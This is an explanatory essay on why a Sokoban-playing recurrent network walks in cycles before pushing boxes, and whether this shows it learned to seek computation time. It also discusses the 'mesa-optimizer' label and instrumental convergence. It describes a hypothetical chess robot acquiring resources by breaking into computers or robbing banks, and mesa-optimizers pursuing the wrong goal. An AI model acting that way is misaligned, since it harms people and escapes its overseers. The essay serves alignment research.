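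A comparison with the ResNet, which almost never circles, is more suggestive. The ResNet after a billion training steps and DRC(3,3) after 100 million both solve 95.4% of unfiltered levels, but the ResNet averages 9.75 points and DRC(3,3) averages 9.58, so DRC(3,3) takes about 1.8 more steps per solved game. Both networks solve 97.9% of levels when the ResNet has trained for two billion steps and DRC(3,3) for 500 million, and the difference is then only about 0.8 steps per solved game.

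We would see this if DRC(3,3) wandered a lot early in training and then partly lost the habit. But the ResNet had trained ten times as long in the first comparison and four times as long in the second, so it had more time to shorten its routes. The extra steps may also come from clumsy pushing rather than cycles.

On medium levels, DRC(3,3) is two points behind the ResNet in the first of these pairs and seven points ahead in the second. Its memory may have become more useful on harder levels between 100 and 500 million steps, and pacing is one possible reason. However, chance can shift a success rate on 1,000 unfiltered levels by about half a point, which corresponds to a few points on medium levels. Taufeeque and colleagues also plotted many checkpoints of all their networks, and networks that were equally good at easy levels were about equally good at harder ones. Any special advantage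 that pacing gives DRC(3,3) on harder levels is therefore apparently not large.

### Two ways training could produce pacing

An untrained agent often moves in cycles. If it picks among its four moves at random, it has a one in four chance of stepping straight back after any step that moves no box. Ignoring walls and boxes, it would do this at least once within its first five moves in about 68% of games. The trained agent averages only about 0.27 cycles per medium level, if the count covers the full set. Training must therefore have removed most of the original cycles, but this doesn't explain where the remaining ones came from.

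The agent may learn to pace from accidental detours. During training, it chooses its moves partly at random, and the algorithm gives it a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. Even after it has learned direct routes, it will sometimes turn around by chance. If it did so on one step in a hundred, it would turn around a million times in 100 million steps. In some of those games, the plan improves during the detour and the agent avoids a bad push. Training then makes the same moves more likely when the hidden state is similar. The agent has to learn only the step away, because an improved plan will normally bring it back.

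Alternatively, the agent may retain cycles that it already makes at the start of training. On levels where the route is clear at once, wandering only loses points, so training gradually removes it. On levels where the extra computation makes up for the lost steps, there is no net pressure to remove wandering, and training may even strengthen it. The agent would then circle mostly where it helps.

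Reward determines where the agent circles in both accounts, so both are compatible with pacing. A different view, which the training schedule gives some support, is that the cycles are ordinary mistakes that training hasn't yet corrected. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, falls steadily to a hundredth of its initial value. During the last tenth of training it is below 11% of the initial value, so a habit that loses only a fraction of a point could survive because the adjustments have become too small to remove it.

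The agent also had more to gain from pacing early in training. At 100 million steps, it failed one unfiltered level for every 21 it solved. For two-step cycles to break even, it would have had to be about twice as likely to pace on levels it would otherwise lose as on levels it would solve anyway. For the finished agent, the ratio is at least twelve. Both figures are too low because they assume that waiting could rescue every failed level, but the difference between them is large. If the agent learned to pace because pacing rescued levels, it probably did so in the first few hundred million steps. Later training on these mostly easy levels may have been reducing the habit, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the planning effect fades because the agent gets better at pacing.

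### Could pacing pay before there was a plan?

Under the acquired account, extra computation must be useful when the agent happens to circle. The best evidence on when it becomes useful comes from Bush and colleagues, who saved their own DRC(3,3) after every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. At each checkpoint, they trained new probes to read the planned movements of the player and the boxes, because the behavior the probes had to predict kept changing. They also gave the agent five thinking steps, measured how much its plan improved, and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels it solved only with those steps.

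At checkpoints with clearer plans, the agent also improved its plan during the pause and solved more extra levels. Most of this development happened in the first 50 million steps, though the probes decoded plans somewhat better from the finished network.

At the earliest checkpoints, then, waiting did little for the agent, even though the forced pause lost it no points. A cycle gives the network similar extra time but does lose points, so it would have been even less worthwhile. Reward could hardly have favored circling as a way to improve plans before the network could form them. The cycles in the first few million steps were presumably aimless wandering, so the account in which training retained them has to explain how they later became useful.

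This sets a rough lower limit on when pacing could begin, but nearly everything about a network improves early in training, so two measures can rise together without one causing the other. Bush and colleagues changed what the fully trained agent did by editing its plan, which makes a causal connection more likely. They also counted the levels that the agent solved because of the pause without subtracting any that it failed because of the pause, which probably overstates the benefit.

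The benefit of waiting at a given stage also depends on the network. Bush and colleagues trained two others for 100 million steps, each with nine layers of computation per move. DRC(9,1), which runs nine layers once, solved 94.2% of unseen levels, and five thinking steps let it solve an additional 5.3% of medium levels. DRC(1,9), which runs a single layer nine times, solved 84.9% of unseen levels, but the same pause let it solve only an additional 0.8% of medium levels, so an agent like it would have had almost nothing to gain from pacing at that point.

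The two groups' timings aren't directly comparable because the groups adjusted their networks at different rates. FAR.AI adjusted its network after every 5,120 steps of play, or about 13,700 times in the first 70 million steps. Bush and colleagues used much smaller batches. If each batch contained 16 stretches of 20 steps, they adjusted theirs about 156,000 times in 50 million steps.

Unlike FAR.AI's agent, Bush and colleagues' agent could choose to stay where it was, and it lost only 0.01 points per step. If it learned to wait, it could do so by standing still before its first push, which would be easier to interpret than a walk out and back. They do not report how often it did this at any checkpoint. It had evidently not learned to wait everywhere it should, since it rushed on the corridor levels.

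### Counting cycles at saved checkpoints

Other researchers can probably find out when FAR.AI's agent began to pace by testing its saved checkpoints. FAR.AI's online collection of trained networks, *learned-planner*, has folders for five runs of DRC(3,3) under the label "Upload all the checkpoints", and it also has five runs of DRC(1,1). In *Trained learned planners*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) identify the run they used in the paper and give the path to its final checkpoint, which has the number of training steps in its name. If the saved checkpoints are too far apart, researchers could repeat the run using the command in the team's training code, AlignmentResearch's *Train Learned Planners*.

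The basic experiment is to play the same medium levels at each checkpoint and count the cycles before the first push. This leaves out the aimless walking in lost games, which would otherwise dominate the early checkpoints. The agent should always take its most likely move, so that it doesn't turn around by chance. Using all five runs would help separate a real trend from the swings the team saw in training.

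The number of cycles should fall at first under every explanation, because the agent starts out moving more or less at random. The explanations differ on what happens next:

| Measurement | Acquired | Retained where useful | Uncorrected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cycles per level | Fall, then rise once waiting helps | Fall, then level off | Keep falling, but more slowly |
| Share of cycles on levels where a pause helps | Rises as new cycles appear there | Rises as other cycles disappear | Changes little, or rises slightly |
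| Reward if the agent skips the cycle | Lower | Lower | The same or higher |

A rise after the initial fall would be the clearest result, since neither of the other explanations predicts one. If the count only falls, the third measurement matters most. In it, researchers force the agent to skip a cycle, as suggested earlier. If the cycle was useful, skipping it should lose the agent more points over the rest of the level than it saves in steps.

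Researchers could also use the checkpoints to test FAR.AI's explanation of the fade. They could select the medium levels that the network solved only with thinking steps after 200 million steps of training but solves without them at the end, and watch how the finished network starts them. If it usually circles before its first push, and fails when it has to skip the cycle, it has learned to make the thinking time that experimenters once had to provide. If it instead walks straight to the right box, it has become better at Sokoban.

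## Whether the agent seeks computation as a means to an end

Even if those experiments showed that reward made the agent circle and that circling improves its play, the agent might not be seeking computation the way a student seeks more time in an exam. The student knows that more time would help, but the agent may only have learned to keep away from boxes in certain positions.

Extra time is an instrumental goal for the student, who pursues it because it helps achieve something else. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake. The Sokoban agent earns reward for putting boxes on targets but not for computation, so if it pursues computation at all, it presumably does so as a means to an end.

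### Why computation helps with almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies, or "drives", including a drive to acquire resources, unless something explicitly counteracted them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. If it always takes the actions that lead to the most wins, it will try to get more of both, even by breaking into computers or robbing banks, because nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

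Most goals require resources, and more resources usually allow a better result, so systems with very different goals would share the subgoal of acquiring resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. He adds that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize what would be useful to them. He also thinks "drive" is a misleading word, because it suggests an urge that willpower can resist. Filing a tax return helps people with all sorts of goals, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

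The Sokoban agent fits the first half of this argument, since more computation helps it play better. The second half requires an agent that can work out where its actions lead. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) also describes a slower process that doesn't require this ability. Competitors in a market, or competing species, exploit an agent's irrational behavior, which pushes it toward behavior that serves its goals. This pressure only acts on weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting, while a system that examines itself can also fix weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet.

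Reinforcement learning is more like the slower process. It strengthens behavior that happened to go well in past games, whether or not the network could have predicted the result. Similarly, a young squirrel buries nuts before it has ever seen a winter, and it doesn't need to know that they are a means to survival. A person who expects a hard winter might fill a freezer or move in with relatives. The squirrel and the person differ most in new situations, where only the person can find another way to survive.

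### A strategy for getting computation

FAR.AI interprets pacing as a strategy. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues first wrote that the network "learns to take time to think", and Taufeeque and colleagues later called pacing a "meta-strategy" and most cycles "deliberate". The strongest version of this claim is that something in the network tracks how much the agent would benefit from more computation, and that the agent circles when the benefit is large enough.

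There is a good case that the agent seeks computation as a means to an end. Two billion steps of training did not remove the cycles, most of them start early, and most disappear when the agent is forced to take thinking steps instead. Networks that could stand still did so in place of much of their circling, as one would expect if the purpose of circling was to wait.

The retraining result shows that waiting increases reward, but not that any network can choose between ways of waiting. Each new network learned from scratch with a single penalty for standing still, and none switched from walking to standing in response to a change in that penalty. The result looks like the behavior of an agent choosing among several means to the same end because training adjusted each network to its own penalty over hundreds of millions of steps.

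If the agent follows a strategy in the strong sense, it should circle more when extra time would help more. It should wait in an unfamiliar trap if waiting would let it recognize the trap, and it shouldn't wait when its plan is shaky but no better plan exists. The corridor levels that Bush and colleagues designed are a problem for this reading, because their agent could solve most of them after a forced pause but never paused on its own.

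One could reply that people who are confidently wrong don't stop to think either. An agent can only respond to signs of trouble it can detect, and an open target right next to a box gives no such sign. This is a fair defense, but it only requires the agent to track how settled its plan is, rather than the value of computation.

### A habit of not pushing too soon

A simpler reading is that training gave the agent a habit of not pushing boxes while its plan is unsettled. The agent still has to make a move, so it walks. Walking gives the network time to finish the plan, and then the agent pushes. This reading doesn't require the network to represent computation or its value.

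Training could also produce this habit just by discouraging bad pushes. To reinforce waiting directly, the algorithm has to connect a wait with a reward that may come thirty moves later. A bad push gives a much quicker signal. In the earlier worked example, a push that turned an even chance of solving the level into certain failure would lower the value of the position from 1.64 to −1.26. If the network recognizes that the level has become unsolvable, its reward estimate drops on the next step, and training makes that push less likely in similar positions. The probabilities of the four moves must add up to one, so harmless moves, including those that make up circling, become more likely.

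The habit reading predicts that the agent circles when the network has no push ready, even if more time can't help. The circling in lost games fits this, although an agent that can't stand still would have to do something similar under any reading. The corridor levels fit better, because the agent has an obvious push available from the start and the habit would not make it wait.

The level where the agent keeps pushing two boxes on and off the same target also fits. The agent has a settled plan for each box, but the plans fail in combination. An agent that tracked the value of further thought would ideally notice that it was making no progress, though extra time might not have helped it on this level.

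The habit reading can explain almost any result if researchers call the plan unsettled whenever the agent circles and settled whenever it rushes. The reading is testable only if they measure how settled the plan is before they look at what the agent does. They can do this using the path channels, which store the planned moves. For instance, they could measure the gap in strength between the strongest route to a push and the alternatives, and check whether the agent circles when the gap is below some threshold.

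A commenter on the team's forum post proposed something close to this habit in the language of shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed in 2022 to explain how reward shapes an agent. They suggest that training usually produces many separate influences on behavior, called shards, each active in situations like those where reward strengthened it. One shard might push the Sokoban agent toward a nearby box, and another might steer it away from corners. The commenter suggested that pacing could be a "meta-shard", a learned tendency to walk around at the start so that there is time to plan. This tendency would change when the other shards act.

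The commenter was concerned that if a shard can manage the agent's own thinking, shard theory may no longer differ much from the view that agents pursue goals. This concern seems too pessimistic for a meta-shard as simple as this habit. A tendency to wait until a plan settles is still tied to particular situations and need not involve a goal. The concern would be more serious if the agent gained extra computation in different, unfamiliar ways.

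### Indecision that training has not removed

The cycles could also be indecision that remains after training, with the player turning around because the plan is still changing. These mistakes may have persisted because they lose so little reward. If so, the cycles do provide extra computation, but training did not reinforce them for that reason.

The toy level with two equally good routes is the clearest example of indecision. Indecision can also explain the early cycles, the poor plans at the start of a cycle, and most of the effect of forced thinking. It explains the retrained networks less well, because standing still is not a false start. If an indecisive agent learned to stand still until it had chosen where to go, it would already have the habit of pausing to gain computation time.

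Different cycles may have different causes, so each reading could be right about some of the 13,702 cycles. Training could also have turned one into another, for example by removing indecision where it was harmful and leaving it where the delay helped. The readings make different predictions in several experiments that would be fairly easy to run:

| Experiment | Strategy | Habit | Indecision |
|---|---|---|---|
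| Insert a settled plan that the network could recognize as bad if it had more time | Agent may still wait | Agent pushes | Agent pushes |
| Keep two equally good routes from settling | Agent picks one and goes | Agent keeps circling | Agent turns back and forth |
| Make the agent skip a cycle | Later play gets worse | Later play gets worse | Later play stays about the same |
| Retrain with less discounting of delayed rewards | More circling | More circling | About as much circling |

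The team already has a way to do the second experiment. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study of the network's internals, again describes the edit that kept both routes active. Counting cycles in the edited network would show what the agent does when it can't settle on a plan.

### Does the network compare plans?

An agent that compares possible futures could in principle compare pushing a box now with waiting and pushing it later, but one that only extends and prunes routes for boxes has no obvious way to do this. Evidence about how the agent searches therefore affects how plausible it is that the agent paces as a strategy to gain computation time.

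In the October 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the values a search would need. The network outputs one estimate of future reward, but it would need a value for each plan to choose among them. The researchers trained value probes to predict the network's estimate from its hidden state. Probes that used the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in the estimate, depending on the layer. Probes that used one square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2%.

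Taufeeque and colleagues inspected the single-square readings by eye and found no pattern of different values along rival routes, which might have appeared if the network scored rival plans separately. They could also recover nearly all of the estimate from the average of each channel over the board, which discards the routes' locations. This fits their view that the network counts planned squares. Such a count gives a value for the whole current plan and can't show which of two plans is better.

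This is a reasonable way to look for search, but finding none is only weak evidence that the network doesn't search. The network might store values in a form that a linear probe can't read, or compare plans too briefly for a visual check to catch.

They also found that the network can revise its plan. On a nearly empty level, they edited the hidden state for four steps to send a box along a roundabout route. When they stopped editing on the fifth step, the agent found a shorter route and took it. A search program would do this, but so would a network that keeps extending new paths from the box's current position.

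The agent's failure on very long levels is harder to reconcile with a general search. The team built zigzag levels with few real choices but long routes, in which the agent has to push boxes through a series of vertical lanes. The agent solved every such level up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16 upward, however many thinking steps it got. A search program with enough time and memory would eventually solve the larger levels too.

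Taufeeque and colleagues later got the network to solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares by applying a factor of 1.2 to some of the weights that extend its paths. Long paths had apparently been fading before they could connect. Pacing would not have helped, because the network needed a stronger signal, which more time did not provide. These boards are much larger than the ones the agent trained on, and the researchers had to replace its output stage to run it on them, so the limit may rarely matter in normal play.

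### The feature-extraction objection

Bush and colleagues' agent performs better when given thinking steps. They call this planning-like behavior because a planner could use the time to refine its plan, but other kinds of network might benefit too.

The forum commenter who raised feature extraction suggested that extra time might only work like extra depth. For example, the network could then recognize that a certain arrangement of walls and boxes means it should push a box left, without working through what would happen afterward.

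Taufeeque and colleagues partly address this in the October 2024 paper. If extra passes helped mainly by letting each square take in more of the board, the ResNet should have an advantage, because it covers a much larger area in a single pass, but it plays worse than the DRC network. The DRC network also has a summary of the whole board, which makes it less reliant on information spreading from square to square. This evidence is weak, as the researchers acknowledge, since the two networks differ in many other ways.

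The plan inside the ResNet is also a problem for the commenter's contrast. In the May 2025 version, probes trained on individual layers showed the plan improving through the early and middle layers, reaching an F1 score of 63.9%, and a probe trained on all the layers together scored 84.5%. So a deep network can extract features that amount to a plan, and showing that extra time works like extra depth would not settle whether the agent is planning.

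The objection matters less for pacing than for whether the network is an optimizer. An agent could learn to wait for better features just as it could learn to wait for a better plan, but the definition of an optimizer that the commenter relied on requires internal search.

### The mesa-optimizer dispute

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in 2019 for a trained model that is itself an optimizer, meaning it searches for actions or plans that serve some objective. The training algorithm is the outer optimizer. AI safety researchers worry that the model's objective could differ from the one training rewarded, so that the model competently pursues the wrong goal. FAR.AI chose the Sokoban network partly as a small, manageable case for studying this.

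The team's description of the network has changed several times:

| Date | Work | Position |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Forum post | The network is a clear-cut mesa-optimizer |
| October 2024 | Main paper | The evidence "highly suggests" search, but rules of thumb remain possible |
| May 2025 | Revised main paper | No explicit search found, with low confidence |
| 2025 | *Interpreting learned search* | The network is a mesa-optimizer with a learned value function |
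| 2026 | Conference slides | "Concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" |

The first claim was less firm than it looks in the table. In the comments under the forum post, a member of the team called the network a very good candidate but said it was not yet clear how good. In the summary for general readers, Taufeeque and colleagues described the work only as a first step toward detecting mesa-optimizers.

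The later return to the stronger claim rests on much better knowledge of the network. By then the researchers had traced how it builds and prunes paths. But they had also changed what they were looking for. Earlier, they had looked for complete plans, held side by side, each with its own value. In *Interpreting learned search*, they list four components of a search algorithm and look for something comparable to each in the network:

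- The path channels, together with channels for boxes and targets, represent the state of the puzzle.
- The kernels that extend a path act as a model of which moves are possible.
- Larger weights for going straight than for turning, along with other learned preferences, guide which paths to try.
- The strength of the markings along a path acts as its value, since the strongest path suppresses its rivals.

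The last comparison is the most important and the most doubtful. In its favor, dead ends weaken a path and stronger paths win out, which is much of what a value does in a search. The May 2025 probes could have missed this kind of value because they tested for the network's estimate of total reward, which is a different quantity from the strength of a path.

But a search evaluates plans by their predicted outcomes, and a path's strength is only loosely related to its outcome. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the network handles each box separately and has no unified representation of the state. It can therefore give two boxes sensible routes to the same target without assigning a value to the combined result. In their slides, the team describes the network as having "sort of a value function", which seems about right.

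An older network shows how little the label can require. The post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a FAR.AI experiment from February 2023, which led to the Sokoban work. The network starts at the dead ends of a maze and fills them in until only the path between two chosen points remains. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but says its range of goals is too narrow to be much use for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. The Sokoban network is a considerably better example because it handles traps and conflicting routes. Its goals are still narrow, since an experimenter can move the targets but can't give the network any task other than putting boxes on them.

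If we accept the label, then according to Taufeeque and colleagues the network's internal objective differs from the training reward in one respect, because the path markings leave out the 0.1-point penalty per step. They consider this difference harmless. It would mean that wasting a few moves wouldn't lower the network's own valuation, which makes circling less surprising whatever its cause.

The researchers found that the network optimizes where boxes should go and how the player should reach them, but this does not mean that the agent seeks computation. They have not found that it chooses to walk in a circle because doing so would lead to a better plan. A conventional chess program searches through millions of positions to choose a move, but its programmers usually write separate rules for how long it searches before each move. Likewise, the Sokoban network could search for routes while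 a simple habit determines how long it waits.

### Systems with a separate way to think

Taufeeque and colleagues relate pacing to several of the many other systems that learn to use extra computation. In most of these, the designers provided a way to think that is separate from acting.

In 2016, Alex Graves proposed adaptive computation time, a method that lets a recurrent network process the same input several times before moving to the next. An additional output controls when it stops. The designer builds in this mechanism and sets a small penalty for each extra pass, and the network learns during training to use more passes only where they improve its answers.

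The Thinker agent of Stephen Chung, Ivan Anokhin and David Krueger (2023), which also plays Sokoban, learns a model of the game and has special actions for trying out moves in that model. In the standard setup, it takes a fixed number of imagined steps before each real one. It learns how to use these steps but doesn't choose how many to take, so it has no need to pace.

Kristopher Jensen, Guillaume Hennequin and Marcelo Mattar (2024) trained an agent, a recurrent network, to reach a goal in a small maze as often as possible in a limited time. At each point the agent could choose to move or to simulate a route, which used up some of the time. It learned to simulate when this was likely to help, and people who played the same mazes tended to pause longer in the places where the agent simulated more. It is easy to tell when this agent is thinking, because simulating a route is a separate action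 that leaves it where it is.

Language models can think by writing. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its R1-Zero model produced longer and longer reasoning as training rewarded it for correct answers. The model learned how much to write, but people had provided a space for reasoning before the answer. The model can also read back intermediate results it has written there. A Sokoban agent moving in circles writes nothing down, so any progress has to stay in its hidden state.

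Training can also lengthen reasoning for reasons other than its usefulness. Zichen Liu and colleagues showed in 2025 that the training method behind R1-Zero spread the penalty for a wrong answer over the answer's length, which encouraged long wrong answers by giving them a smaller penalty per word. Similarly, an increase in the Sokoban agent's computation during training doesn't by itself show that training increased it because it helped.

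The closest parallel to pacing may be an experiment by Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman (2024), who trained language models to write a row of dots before an answer. The dots contain no reasoning, but each one gives the model more computation, and the models did much better on certain artificial problems with the dots than when they answered immediately. They needed carefully designed training examples to learn to use the dots. The Sokoban agent had no such examples, but its task was easier in one way because its network has a memory that carries unfinished work from one step to the next.

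The original Sokoban agent had no separate way to think. If the strategy or the habit reading is right, it learned in training to gain computation time with moves that the designers had provided for walking. That would make pacing more interesting than a learned stopping rule, but also harder to confirm. Researchers can count simulated routes or words of reasoning, but an ordinary step looks the same whether the agent is going somewhere or waiting. The retrained networks are an intermediate case, because they could stand still but had no instruction to use that action for waiting.

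This second use need not involve any cleverness, because the network computes on every move and the agent gains computation time from almost any move that doesn't finish the level. Hanna and Corrado's small grid agent likewise came to use its ordinary moves to switch between goals when it had no separate channel for doing so.

### Why a few steps do not show a drive for resources

Even if the Sokoban agent does circle to gain computation, this differs in several ways from a general tendency to acquire resources. For example, the agent uses a few more of its own moves, whereas Omohundro's chess robot breaks into other people's computers.

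The agent can't acquire anything outside the game. It can't make its network run more often per move or extend the time limit. With nine layers per move and 120 moves per game, it can use at most 1,080 layers of sequential computation on a level, and it gives up whatever is left when it finishes. It can only affect how it uses this allowance, which in Omohundro's account is closer to efficiency than to acquisition. He describes a "resource balance principle", by which a system shifts resources between its parts until a little more would help every part equally. An agent that divides its early moves between walking and planning faces a small version of this problem.

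The computation the agent gains by pacing on one level also can't help it on the next, because its hidden state resets at the start of every level. By contrast, a chess robot that obtains a faster computer plays better in every later game. This lasting benefit is much of the reason resources would be valuable to so many agents.

The convergence argument is also about agents with different goals, while all of FAR.AI's networks learned the same game with nearly the same rewards. Researchers could test a modest version of the argument in Sokoban by training identical networks on different tasks, such as pushing boxes into corners or collecting objects in the right order, and checking whether early circling appears in all of them. If it appeared wherever a hasty move could do permanent damage, networks would be learning to use extra computation for a range of goals, though still only inside a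 game.

Training could only reinforce ways of gaining time that the agent tried in ordinary levels, but an agent that understood computation as a resource should also recognize opportunities it had never used before. The corridor levels suggest that this kind of network doesn't reliably recognize opportunities to gain time even within Sokoban, where the opportunity is familiar and only the trap is new.

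None of this counts against Omohundro's argument as it applies to more capable systems. Bostrom expects agents to recognize instrumental reasons more reliably as they become more intelligent, and a network with 1.29 million parameters is a very weak test of that. Bostrom also warns against reading human motives into simple machines, as when someone says a vending machine is taking a long time to think about their hot chocolate. It is easy to make the same mistake when watching a Sokoban agent pace before it touches a box.

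A more direct test would offer the agent extra computation that it has to seek out. Researchers could mark certain floor squares and run the network nine times instead of three whenever the player stands on one. They could train the agent on levels where those squares are close to its starting point, and test it on levels where reaching them takes a long detour. If the agent made the detour only when its plan was poor and extra computation would improve the plan, that would be much better evidence that it treats computation as worth getting. An agent that only had a habit of not pushing too soon would have no particular reason to make the detour.
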